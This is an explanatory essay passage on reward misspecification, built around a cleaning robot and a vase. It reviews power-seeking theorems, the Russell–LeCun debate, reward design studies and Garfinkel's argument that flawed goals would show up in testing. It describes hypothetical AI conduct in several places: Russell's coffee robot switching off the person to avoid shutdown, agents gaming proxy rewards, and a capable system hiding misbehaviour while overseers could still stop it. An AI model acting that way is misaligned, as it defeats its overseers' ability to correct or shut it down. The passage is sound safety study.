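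Turner replied that he had stated the claim imprecisely, and had meant that most agents will not break the vase *immediately*, though they might eventually. A later version of the paper includes the word "immediately". The critic thought the swap defeated this claim too, but Turner answered that the swap doesn't work when the claim has to hold at every discount rate.

The four conditions of the two-route room, dusty or clean with the vase whole or broken, show what Turner and the critic each had in mind. Suppose again that the robot can't put dust back or mend the vase. Suppose also that only the condition at the end of the day earns a reward, and consider every way of assigning four different values to the four conditions. In half of these assignments, the best condition has a whole vase, so breaking it would be a mistake. In the other half, the best condition has a broken vase, and the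 robot can break it now or later with the same result. Breaking the vase now is therefore never strictly better, which supports Turner's revised claim. But in half of the assignments the robot still does best to end the day with a broken vase, as the critic's pairing suggests. If rewards also arrive during the day, some reward functions will favour breaking the vase at once.

Neither answer helps the owner much, because designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling values. The reward in the two-route example ignores the vase.

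The theorems also assume that the robot follows the best possible policy and can observe the whole state of its surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents need not come close to the best policy and that nobody can observe the whole real world. They replaced these assumptions with a broader condition called *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing the target of a decision-making process can change what the process chooses. They found that this condition is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. But in 2023, Turner called his account of the earlier theorems practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treated reward functions as goals when they are usually used to adjust a policy during training.

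*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also implies that if most reward functions favour keeping options open, most favour not being switched off, since a robot that is off has no options. The incentive that might lead a robot to keep a vase intact could also bring it into conflict with people.

### The robot that fetches the coffee

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that warned against rewarding a robot for the dirt it collects, made this case in the 2019 debate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy is to press the button, and Russell stressed that the robot needs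 no built-in survival instinct or desire for power to reach it.

Let the coffee be worth 1 point, and let p be the probability that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the toy problem, this risk adds a penalty k for pressing the button, and the robot then presses it only if k is less than p. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could use gentler means, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only described the best policy in the problem as he had defined it, and that people also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

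LeCun argued that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. His main point was that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal "without some safeguard terms in the objective". He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect engineers to leave out the brakes. He is right about the toy problem, where a penalty of more than 1 point for pressing the button outweighs anything the robot could gain, just as a penalty of more than 0.2 points protects the vase.

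That answer works because somebody has already thought of the button. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that an objective would need more exceptions than anybody could write one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell took the same decision as evidence for his own side, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

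The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute came down to whether people can deal with imperfect objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, later argued that both sides should have asked how probable it is that a machine will seek power, given its surroundings and the objectives people are likely to give it. That seems fair, because Russell had shown that such behaviour can be optimal and LeCun had shown that a designer who foresees it can prevent it, but neither result gives a probability.

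*Fetch The Coffee!*, a blog post from October 2019, questions whether any real coffee-fetching machine would be so single-minded. One of the two machines it compares, the "Javan Roomba", is a small robot with a cup holder on top. Its programmers have settled what counts as coffee and how to carry it. Nothing in its design lets it attack anybody, though it might spill hot coffee on someone's ankle.

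The "Promethean Servant" can carry out requests that nobody trained it for. When it hears "Fetch the coffee!", it has to work out whose coffee is meant and recognize that a photograph of a cup won't do and that it shouldn't take a needlessly long route. The post asks why a machine that gets all of this right would count killing somebody on the way as success, and concludes that it may be harder than expected to build a machine that is generally intelligent but doesn't acquire at least some safeguards as a result.

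Commenters replied that the Servant's real objective would be to satisfy requests, or some proxy for that. It might fetch coffee sensibly and still pursue the larger objective in a terrible way, for example by breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. This depends on whether a system that knows what people want will act on that knowledge. Another reply was that the small robot is safe because people can consider everything it might do before they turn it on. They can't consider everything a general AI might do to solve the problems they would most like it to solve.

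Like the Javan Roomba in the coffee argument, a household vacuum cleaner cannot attack its owner and has no plan involving its off switch. It can still break a vase, because that takes only a moving machine and a fragile object. The two dangers therefore require different evidence, and a safe record with off switches is weak evidence that a robot won't break vases.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

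So far, the designer has left the vase out of the reward function. A designer who includes it must decide whether an intact vase is a final goal or only an instrumental one, and a small mistake here can matter a great deal. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use chess as a case where the answer is clear. A player wants to win and protects the queen only as a means to winning, so the right reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

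Outside such games, designers often reward the means as well as the end, because frequent small rewards help a machine learn faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states to show that this can go badly wrong, even when the robot earns points for things that people value.

In a household version, the owner values a dinner with guests at 100 points. The robot must first spend a day preparing, which is worth −1 because the furniture is in everyone's way. After each dinner, an average of 98 ordinary days, worth nothing, pass before the robot can start preparing again. Once it has started preparing, it can either let the dinner go ahead the next day or keep preparing. The designer gives the robot 5 points for each day of preparation, because good preparation leads to good dinners.

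| What the robot does | True reward per day | Proxy score per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepares | 0 | 0 |
| Prepares, then lets the dinner happen | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Prepares for ever | −1 | 5 |

The robot scores highest by preparing forever, which is the worst outcome for the owner. Any reward above about 1.01 points per day of preparation has the same effect, although this threshold is only around 1% of what the dinner is worth.

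To define this kind of mistake, Marklund and colleagues distinguish between a state's reward, r, and its *value*, V<sub>*</sub>, which also counts the rewards that can be expected to follow under the best policy, compared with the long-run average. A day of preparation has a reward of −1 but a high value, because a dinner follows. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a shift or a change of scale,

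r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV<sub>*</sub>,

where β is above 0 and at most 1. In the household version, a β of a little over 2% is enough to make the robot prepare for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small a share of value is mixed in, the robot ends up with the worst possible result if the final goal is rewarding enough and the wait between chances is long enough.

The theorem covers only their three-state example. They expect the problem to arise elsewhere when the robot can't often return to high-reward states and can easily stay in states that have high value but much lower rewards than average. If the robot could complete the whole cycle in ten days, the 5 points for preparation would do no harm, because letting the dinners happen would score 10.5 a day by the proxy and preparing forever would score only 5.

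Rewarding the robot for keeping a vase intact can create the same trap. Suppose the designer in the two-route example adds 0.2 points for every minute that the vase is whole, and the job ends when the last dust is gone. Each extra minute now adds 0.2 points and subtracts 0.1, so the robot scores highest by leaving a little dust and never finishing. A single penalty when the vase breaks would avoid this, because the robot would no longer gain points for each minute the vase stays whole.

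Marklund and colleagues collect examples of similar behaviour from earlier experiments. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it kept circling to hit the same ones without finishing a lap. An agent that learned to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, so it circled the destination instead of arriving. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed there.

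Designers can sometimes prevent this with a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Roughly, the robot gives back the reward for a helpful state when it leaves that state, so it gains nothing overall by staying there or going round in circles. In the dinner example, it would get 5 points when it started preparing and lose 5 when it stopped. The reward still helps the robot learn but doesn't change which policy is best. But the designer has to know which rewards are for means.

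That is harder when a model learns the reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, so it has to distinguish the two. Standard methods assume that people compare only the rewards in the examples they are shown. If people also consider what each example is likely to lead to, a model trained this way on unlimited choices between single steps learns the value of each state instead of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their three-state example this also gives the worst result, provided the final goal is worth slightly more than 1 point. More data of the same kind would not help, but a better model of how people choose might.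 Van Roy describes one that learns reward and value separately.

The same mistake could lead a machine to avoid being switched off, though not for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot. Suppose people want a machine to shut itself down, and reward it for each step towards doing so. If it can repeat those steps, it may get the most reward by repeating them and never shutting down.

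## Testing the reward function, and whether a bad one would be noticed in time

Designers rarely have to get a reward function right the first time. They usually write one, train a robot on it, watch what the robot does and then change the function. The danger from a faulty reward function therefore depends on whether this process exposes the fault before the robot can do serious harm.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

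Driving is a good first case because the job is fairly narrow and everyone agrees that crashing is bad. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. They studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details, and applied eight simple checks for common mistakes.

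One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Hardly anybody would prefer the crash. Nine of the reward functions could be worked out in enough detail to score both cases, and seven of them scored the crash higher. This can happen when the points for half a journey outweigh the penalty for crashing.

The other two functions failed a stricter check, which adds a third drive that arrives safely. The reviewers calculated how often a car could crash before setting out would score no better than staying parked, and compared the result with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing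 video game, so real-world standards of safety don't apply to it.)

The same checks work on the cleaning robot. Suppose it cleans half the room in 2 minutes and then breaks the vase. It scores 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 points, against 0 for never leaving its dock. A 0.3-point penalty was enough to make it take the long route, but here it only lowers the score to 4.5, so the function still ranks a half-clean room with a broken vase above a dusty room with an intact one.

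A penalty of 300 points puts these two outcomes in the right order. But the robot may be unable to clean the room without some risk to the vase. A safe job earns 9.4 points and a job that ends halfway with a breakage earns 4.8 − 300 = −295.2, so setting out scores better on average than staying on the dock as long as fewer than about 1 job in 32 ends in a breakage. An owner who would accept only 1 breakage in 1,000 jobs needs a penalty of about 9,400 points.

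Knox and colleagues also found that the reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as results. One function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the car drove satisfactorily.

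This process seems to catch some mistakes and miss others. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these publications, and suggested that trial and error would probably have exposed any that arose. Yet most of the reward functions it produced still scored a crash above staying parked. A car can drive acceptably with such a function, because arriving safely scores higher still. The fault matters only when a safe arrival is unlikely, such as in a severe storm, when a sensible person would stay at home, so a team that never tests its car in those conditions has no reason to notice it.

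One argument for lenient penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves. This works only if someone remembers to raise the penalty and knows what the proper level is.

### Thirty experts and a toy task

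In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to solve a toy task by designing a reward function. An agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task is to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

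Participants only had to choose four numbers for the reward function, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents to see how their choices worked. A simple answer was to give 1 point for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and nothing otherwise.

| Agent's condition | Simple answer | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
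|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both participants' functions give the most points to the best condition and the fewest to the worst, which looks sensible. But under Participant 25's function, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. It collects 0.3 points at most steps there, whereas a trip to the food risks several steps in a row at −1. Like the robot that keeps preparing for a dinner party, it earns more by repeating a preparatory step than by reaching the goal.

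Participant 23 noticed this problem and said aloud that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water. The participant's submitted function still gave 0.5 points for that condition. It worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

That pattern was common. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the corners were opposite. Just over half of the experts had failed to express the task. Each new training run placed the food and water at random, with a one in three chance of opposite corners, so a participant who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing the harder layout.

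Booth and colleagues traced most of these failures to participants judging how good each condition was by itself, which 83% of them did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants also added rewards for things like drinking, though every available algorithm could learn the task without those rewards.

Another weakness of trial and error is that the results depend on the learning method as well as the reward function. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen had rejected a function that did far better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking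 was almost unrelated to the old one. A manufacturer that changes its training method should therefore test its reward function again.

Experts may do worse in an hour on a toy task than they would on a real project, which allows far more time for checking. But this task was also far easier than cleaning a house. It had no vase to forget, the right function was short, and the designers knew exactly what they wanted. Half of them still failed, and their difficulty was a practical one.

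### Better tools, and faults that a video doesn't show

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that might help. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. They watched 15 pairs of video clips and knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred. All eleven could see the score their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the tool's output, a number between −1 and 1 that measured how well those scores agreed with the expert's choices.

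Agents trained on the unaided participants' functions landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the group that saw the number. The groups had only five or six people each, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The work remained slow, with an average of 50 changes to the weights in the unaided group and 44 in the other. Participants also started with a list of eight relevant features, so the study doesn't show whether the tool would help somebody who had left out the vase.

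Replacing numerical rewards with plain goals may not help much either. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that users specified tasks about equally well whether they stated a goal or wrote rewards, although they overwhelmingly preferred stating a goal.

Language models can now do the trial and error. They write several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a simulated robot on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. To check whether a high benchmark score means that a robot did what people wanted, two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots.

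A high reward often didn't mean that the robot behaved well. One robot that was supposed to scratch an itch on a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's own reward function, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Other robots were supposed to walk or crawl like a person. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

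The videos didn't reliably reveal failure. On simple jobs such as pressing a button, raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task agreed closely with the benchmark score (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation fell to 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Some of this gap comes from benchmark scores that reward the wrong thing, and some from properties that are hard to see, such as force. With only two raters, the exact figures don't mean much, but the arm still shows the problem, since a force sensor would have detected at once what a viewer could miss.

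### The dust-minimising robot

The evidence so far suggests that people often write bad reward functions, even for narrow tasks, and that they catch the mistakes they can see. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that this should make people less worried about catastrophe. He made the case in a July 2020 episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast and answered objections in an online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

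His example is a robot rewarded for minimising the dust in a house. In training, the robot throws out valuables because they are dusty, and rips open cushions to get at the dust inside. Its builders see this in simulation, long before the robot is good at anything, and realise that the reward function is inadequate.

The builders could try to train the robot to imitate people, but they may not have enough suitable recordings of people cleaning. They could try to learn a reward function from people's judgements, but the methods available in 2020 were probably not good enough. If nothing works, they have no product. Garfinkel concluded that without better methods, the world would probably have no capable cleaning robot, rather than a powerful and destructive one.

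Writing down what a cleaning robot should do may be extremely hard, but failing to do it may still be harmless, because nobody wants to use the robots that fail. Garfinkel wrote that the risk of accidents could be low "even if alignment techniques are very hard to work out". (*Alignment* here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.) He expected commercial pressure to push developers beyond hand-written rewards, and the makers of home robots did later turn largely to methods that learn from people.

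In 2020 he put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was at the low end of estimates by people who worked on the problem, but high enough to justify a lot of work.

### Why Garfinkel rejects process orthogonality

The dust-minimiser is alarming only if it becomes very capable while keeping its foolish goal. Garfinkel thought older arguments about AI risk made this seem likely by assuming that the process of making a system capable is independent of the process of giving it goals, as if engineers would first build a powerful mind and then install a goal in it. He called this assumption the *process orthogonality thesis*.

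Process orthogonality is about how people build minds, unlike Bostrom's better-known *orthogonality thesis*, which is about which minds are possible. In the 2012 paper that used the example of tax returns, Bostrom argued that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a brilliant machine could have a foolish one. Garfinkel accepts this thesis but denies that it comes close to showing that the risk is high.

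His argument against process orthogonality starts with a loose definition of a goal. A system has a goal if it is sometimes useful to think of the system as trying to achieve it. An untrained cleaning robot bumps around at random, and it isn't useful to think of it as trying to do anything. As training adjusts its policy, the robot begins to move towards dust. Each adjustment makes it both more like something that wants dust gone and better at removing dust. Similarly, he argues, biologists can't sort an animal's genes into one set for goals and another for abilities.

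He conceded that the two can sometimes be separated. A programmer could probably make Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, seem to be trying to lose by putting a minus sign somewhere in its code. It would be worse at losing than it had been at winning, but might still be quite good at it.

A reader objected that Deep Blue's only final goal was to win, that a reinforcement learner's is to maximise its score, and that neither goal changes as the system improves. Garfinkel answered that "goal" is a rough, practical notion, and that there is no definite answer to, for example, what his cat's ultimate goals are.

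They are partly using the word "goal" differently. The cleaning robot's goal stays the same throughout training if "goal" means its reward function, but it changes if "goal" means what the robot is visibly trying to do. Garfinkel's argument depends only on the second meaning, because builders can notice what the robot is trying to do. If a robot's goals become visible while it is still clumsy, its builders get a warning while its mistakes do little harm.

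### Flaws that appear only in a powerful system

A reader called Elliot suggested to Garfinkel that a system might seem to have the right goals throughout training and turn out to have slightly wrong ones only when it was too powerful to stop. As the most powerful agent on Earth, it would also be in a situation that no training could have reproduced.

Garfinkel replied that the builders of a dust-minimiser would see their mistake well before the simulated robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned "how to operate door knobs". He granted that better methods might hide their flaws for longer. For an accident to kill everyone, though, two things would have to be true:

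- Training methods that looked promising would still have to produce systems willing to kill everyone.
- Nobody would notice that these methods had serious problems until such a system existed.

He doubted both conditions. He thought a method that learned from people's preferences would have to be terrible to produce mass murder. He mentioned one counterargument, based on *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a system that pursues its own goals instead of the ones the training rewarded. On the second condition, he expected that if a method tended to produce deceptive systems, people would see failed or minor attempts at deception first.

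This reply assumes that progress is gradual. Garfinkel pictured countless training runs over many years, producing systems of middling ability for many jobs, which would give developers many chances to see what goes wrong. He accepted that the risk would be higher if a single project went quickly from a weak system to an overwhelmingly powerful one.

Another reader, Ofer, asked about the possibility that a much larger version of the system that chooses posts for Facebook's users could learn that depressed people stay on the site longer, and make people depressed only when the company's engineers were unlikely to notice. Garfinkel answered with a simplified system that orders a list of posts and is rewarded for the length of each visit. He said it might cause addiction or political polarisation, but a visit is too short for it to form long-range plans. To discover that it could manipulate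 the outside world, it would have to try many strange strategies that brought very little reward, and people would probably notice before it did anything drastic.

Ofer replied that the company has a reason to reward longer-term results. A vicious post might draw somebody into hours of argument today and then drive them off the site for months, so a system that counts only today's visit costs the company money. Ofer also pointed out that a system clever enough to plan would avoid conspicuous misbehaviour as long as people could switch it off, but didn't think anyone could be confident about whether it would do something alarming before it became that clever. Garfinkel did not answer this in the discussion.

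His reply is convincing for the dust-minimiser, because a robot that rips up cushions doesn't know that anyone is watching and can't hide the damage while it cleans the house. The reply is less convincing for a system that understands how people test it, because then the lack of visible misbehaviour is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Goals that look right, and harms that pay

Housework is also unusually easy to judge. Anyone can see a ripped cushion, but a city planner's mistakes may take decades to appear, and people may disagree about whether they were mistakes. Suppose an AI planner earned a reward for shortening the average commute. Its plans might lower the average partly by making homes so expensive that people with long commutes moved away, and officials might consider the plans a success for years.

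Garfinkel argued that for many jobs, including city planning and house cleaning, nearly any hand-written reward function will either fail quickly or look inappropriate before training starts, so sensible people will wait for methods that learn what users want. This is a good answer when the reward looks bad, but the journey-time reward looks reasonable. Learning from people's judgements doesn't obviously help if they also judge by average journey time. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had trouble judging even a short video of a robot scratching an arm.

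His conclusion can still hold despite this example, because it concerned accidents that threaten humanity's survival. A bad reward function could harm a city for decades without the planner ever being able to kill anyone on purpose. But the example weakens the broader reassurance that a system with bad goals won't become a product, since people could buy this one and keep it.

A reader also objected that builders may notice harm but have little reason to stop it when it falls on other people. The reader accepted that companies will work hard on problems such as broken household objects, because a cleaning robot that wrecks the house won't sell, but expected most commercial AI to be different. Systems that recommend posts, place advertisements or trade shares may earn their owners the most money when they ignore the interests of users or other investors.

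Garfinkel did not reply to this in the discussion, which is a serious gap because his argument needs builders who both see a problem and want to fix it. A maker of vacuum cleaners mostly meets that condition, because the person who owns the vase is also the customer. The firm might be less eager to fix a robot that wore out its brushes too quickly if it also sold the brushes.

### GPT-3 and capability that comes first

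GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed to some people like a counterexample to Garfinkel's account. It had learned to continue almost any kind of text, and users then decided what to do with it. A reader suggested that this looked more like building a capable system first and choosing its goals later.

Garfinkel replied that GPT-3's goal, so far as it had one, was to produce text that nobody would be surprised to find on the internet, and that training had given it this goal at the same time as the ability to achieve it. To make it write better novels than people do, developers would have to change both its abilities and its goal. They would also need some alignment technique, since nobody can write a formula for the quality of a novel.

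That is a fair description of how GPT-3 learned, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Developers can take a model that has already read much of the internet and train it further to be polite or rude, and either way it keeps most of its knowledge. This is more like the minus sign in Deep Blue than the robot learning to find dust. The dust-minimiser's builders get a warning because the robot is still clumsy when its goal first shows. A system that is already capable when it acquires a new goal may skip that stage.

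The same reader also argued that things could be worse if goals and capabilities do develop together. People might know exactly which goals they wanted an AI system to have, but be able to build only systems with other goals. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, but thought that nobody sane would then build the system, because nobody has a reason to knowingly destroy themselves.

He could think of two main ways it might happen anyway. A government might build such a machine as a deterrent, like a nuclear weapon, or a group that wanted to destroy the world might build one. He considered both unlikely, because a deterrent that might kill its owner is a poor one and few people want to destroy the world. But the argument works only if people recognise that the system is that dangerous, so it also depends on the tests.

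### What a thousand test runs can show

Tests find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a fault appears with probability *f* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| How often the fault appears | 100 test runs | 1,000 test runs | 10,000 test runs | 100,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
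| 1 run in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If a fault occurs in 1 run in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test runs will miss it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the testers need about 30,000 runs, which would take one robot 82 years at one run a day. If the manufacturer sells 100,000 robots and each cleans once a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. Even if 1,000 test runs go perfectly, the testers can be 95% confident only that the robot fails less often than about once in 330 runs.

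Whether that is good enough depends on the fault. Across 100,000 homes, customer service might be able to handle ten broken vases a day, but ten fires a day would put the company out of business. Rare faults like these are a practical difficulty, since testers can look for them by running more robots or using a simulator.

Running more tests won't reveal a fault if they all leave out the conditions that cause it. A robot that damages only antique rugs will pass any number of tests in a house without one. In the toy task with food and water, a reward function that failed only when the two were in opposite corners would pass every test that put them in neighbouring corners.

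Testers can find faults in fewer runs by looking for conditions that reveal them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that chooses test scenes for the designer of a driving reward. In simulations, it led to better reward functions than choosing scenes at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. One revealing scene, a nearly empty road with two other cars, looked easy but led the self-driving car to crash. If testers can find conditions that raise the rate of a fault from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it.

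A change in the robot can also invalidate old test results. A robot that has passed all 1,000 tests will start breaking the vase if an update improves its search enough to find the short route.

Garfinkel expects milder failures to come before disasters, so his argument doesn't require tests to reveal every rare disaster. Suppose a flaw in the reward function makes a robot rip open a cushion in 1 run in 100 and start a fire in 1 run in 10,000, by pulling a heater away from the wall to reach the dust behind it. A thousand test runs will almost certainly include a ripped cushion but probably not a fire. If the builders ask why the robot ripped the cushion and replace the goal that led it to do so, they may prevent the fire too. If they only add a penalty for ripping cushions, the fire remains as likely as before, and they no longer see the ripped cushions that could have warned them of the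 flaw.

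## Learning the goal from people instead of writing it

Garfinkel expected sensible builders to give up hand-written rewards for jobs like cleaning and wait for methods that learn what people want. Several such methods exist, and none requires the owner to assign the vase a numerical value. Depending on the method, the owner makes choices, does some cleaning or just lives in the house, and a computer looks for a reward function that would explain what the owner did.

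### Choosing between two clips

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate or describe. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that makes use of this. Three processes run at the same time:

- An agent acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
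- A neural network called a *reward model*, which supplies the predicted reward, adjusts to fit all the choices so far.

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. Write R(A) for the total predicted reward in clip A. The system assumes that

P(the person prefers A to B) = e<sup>R(A)</sup> / (e<sup>R(A)</sup> + e<sup>R(B)</sup>).

If two clips have equal rewards, the person picks each half the time. The larger the gap in reward, the more often the person picks the clip with the higher reward, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

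Suppose an owner compares clips of the two routes and prefers the long one 9 times in 10. The formula then gives R(long) − R(short) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The hand-written reward put the short route ahead by 0.2 points, so the owner's choices have reversed the ranking. (The 2.2 is on the reward model's own scale, not in units of dust.)

The same choices don't determine how much the robot should value the vase relative to time. Let v be the learned penalty for breaking the vase and t the penalty for each minute. The long route takes two minutes more, so the choices establish only that v − 2t = 2.2. If v = 2.2 and t = 0, the robot would never break the vase to save time. If v = 4.2 and t = 1, it would break the vase to save five minutes. The glass lamp doesn't appear in the equation because it stays intact in both clips. A neural network might give lamps a penalty similar to the vase's, but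 the owner's choices don't confirm that this is right.

The gap inferred from the owner's answers also depends on how we assume people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Under that assumption, a 90% preference for the long route implies a gap of about 2.8 instead of 2.2, and a 95% preference implies an infinite gap.

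On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons from people were usually only slightly less useful than perfectly consistent ones from a computer. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

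### Watching people work

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. A robot could instead copy the demonstrated movements, as many home robots now do. Knowing the goal should help more than copying when somebody moves the furniture, or when the robot's body is very different from a person's.

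Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, which makes it hard to infer the right one. An owner who takes the long route ten times in a row may be protecting the vase or may like the view from the window. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes every route equally good.

A common way to rule out the zero reward is to assume that people usually choose the better action but act almost at random when the choice makes little difference. An owner who had no preference between the two routes would take the long one ten times in a row only about once in 1,024 tries. A reward that favours the long route makes the demonstrations far more likely, so the method selects it. But the robot can't determine whether the owner cares about the vase or the view until it observes the owner cleaning with the vase somewhere else.

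### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even a reward written by hand can be evidence of what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that, because designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, a robot should trust the reward in those situations and be unsure about it elsewhere.

Suppose the designer of the two-route robot wrote and tested the reward in a room with no vase. A 300-point penalty for breaking vases would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that vases don't matter. When the robot later encounters a vase, it should seriously consider both that the vase might matter and that it might not.

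Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the probability of a designer writing a particular reward is proportional to e<sup>βV</sup>. V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve the designer's true goal in the situations the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true rewards from the written one, then chooses a plan that does well even under the worst of them.

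"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and the training map contains no lava. In the test maps, lava covers 5% of the ground. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive across it. Robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in the simplest version of the test. They also did much better than the literal robots when they had no sensor designed to detect lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

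This caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. They also concede that their account of designers' mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic ones. This is a weakness because the method relies on the written reward in the situations its author considered. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, just over half of the experts wrote rewards that failed at the task they were given, mostly by making the same mistake.

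### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot can learn something about its owner before it sees the owner do anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged a lived-in room to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken where people walk, they have probably been walking around it.

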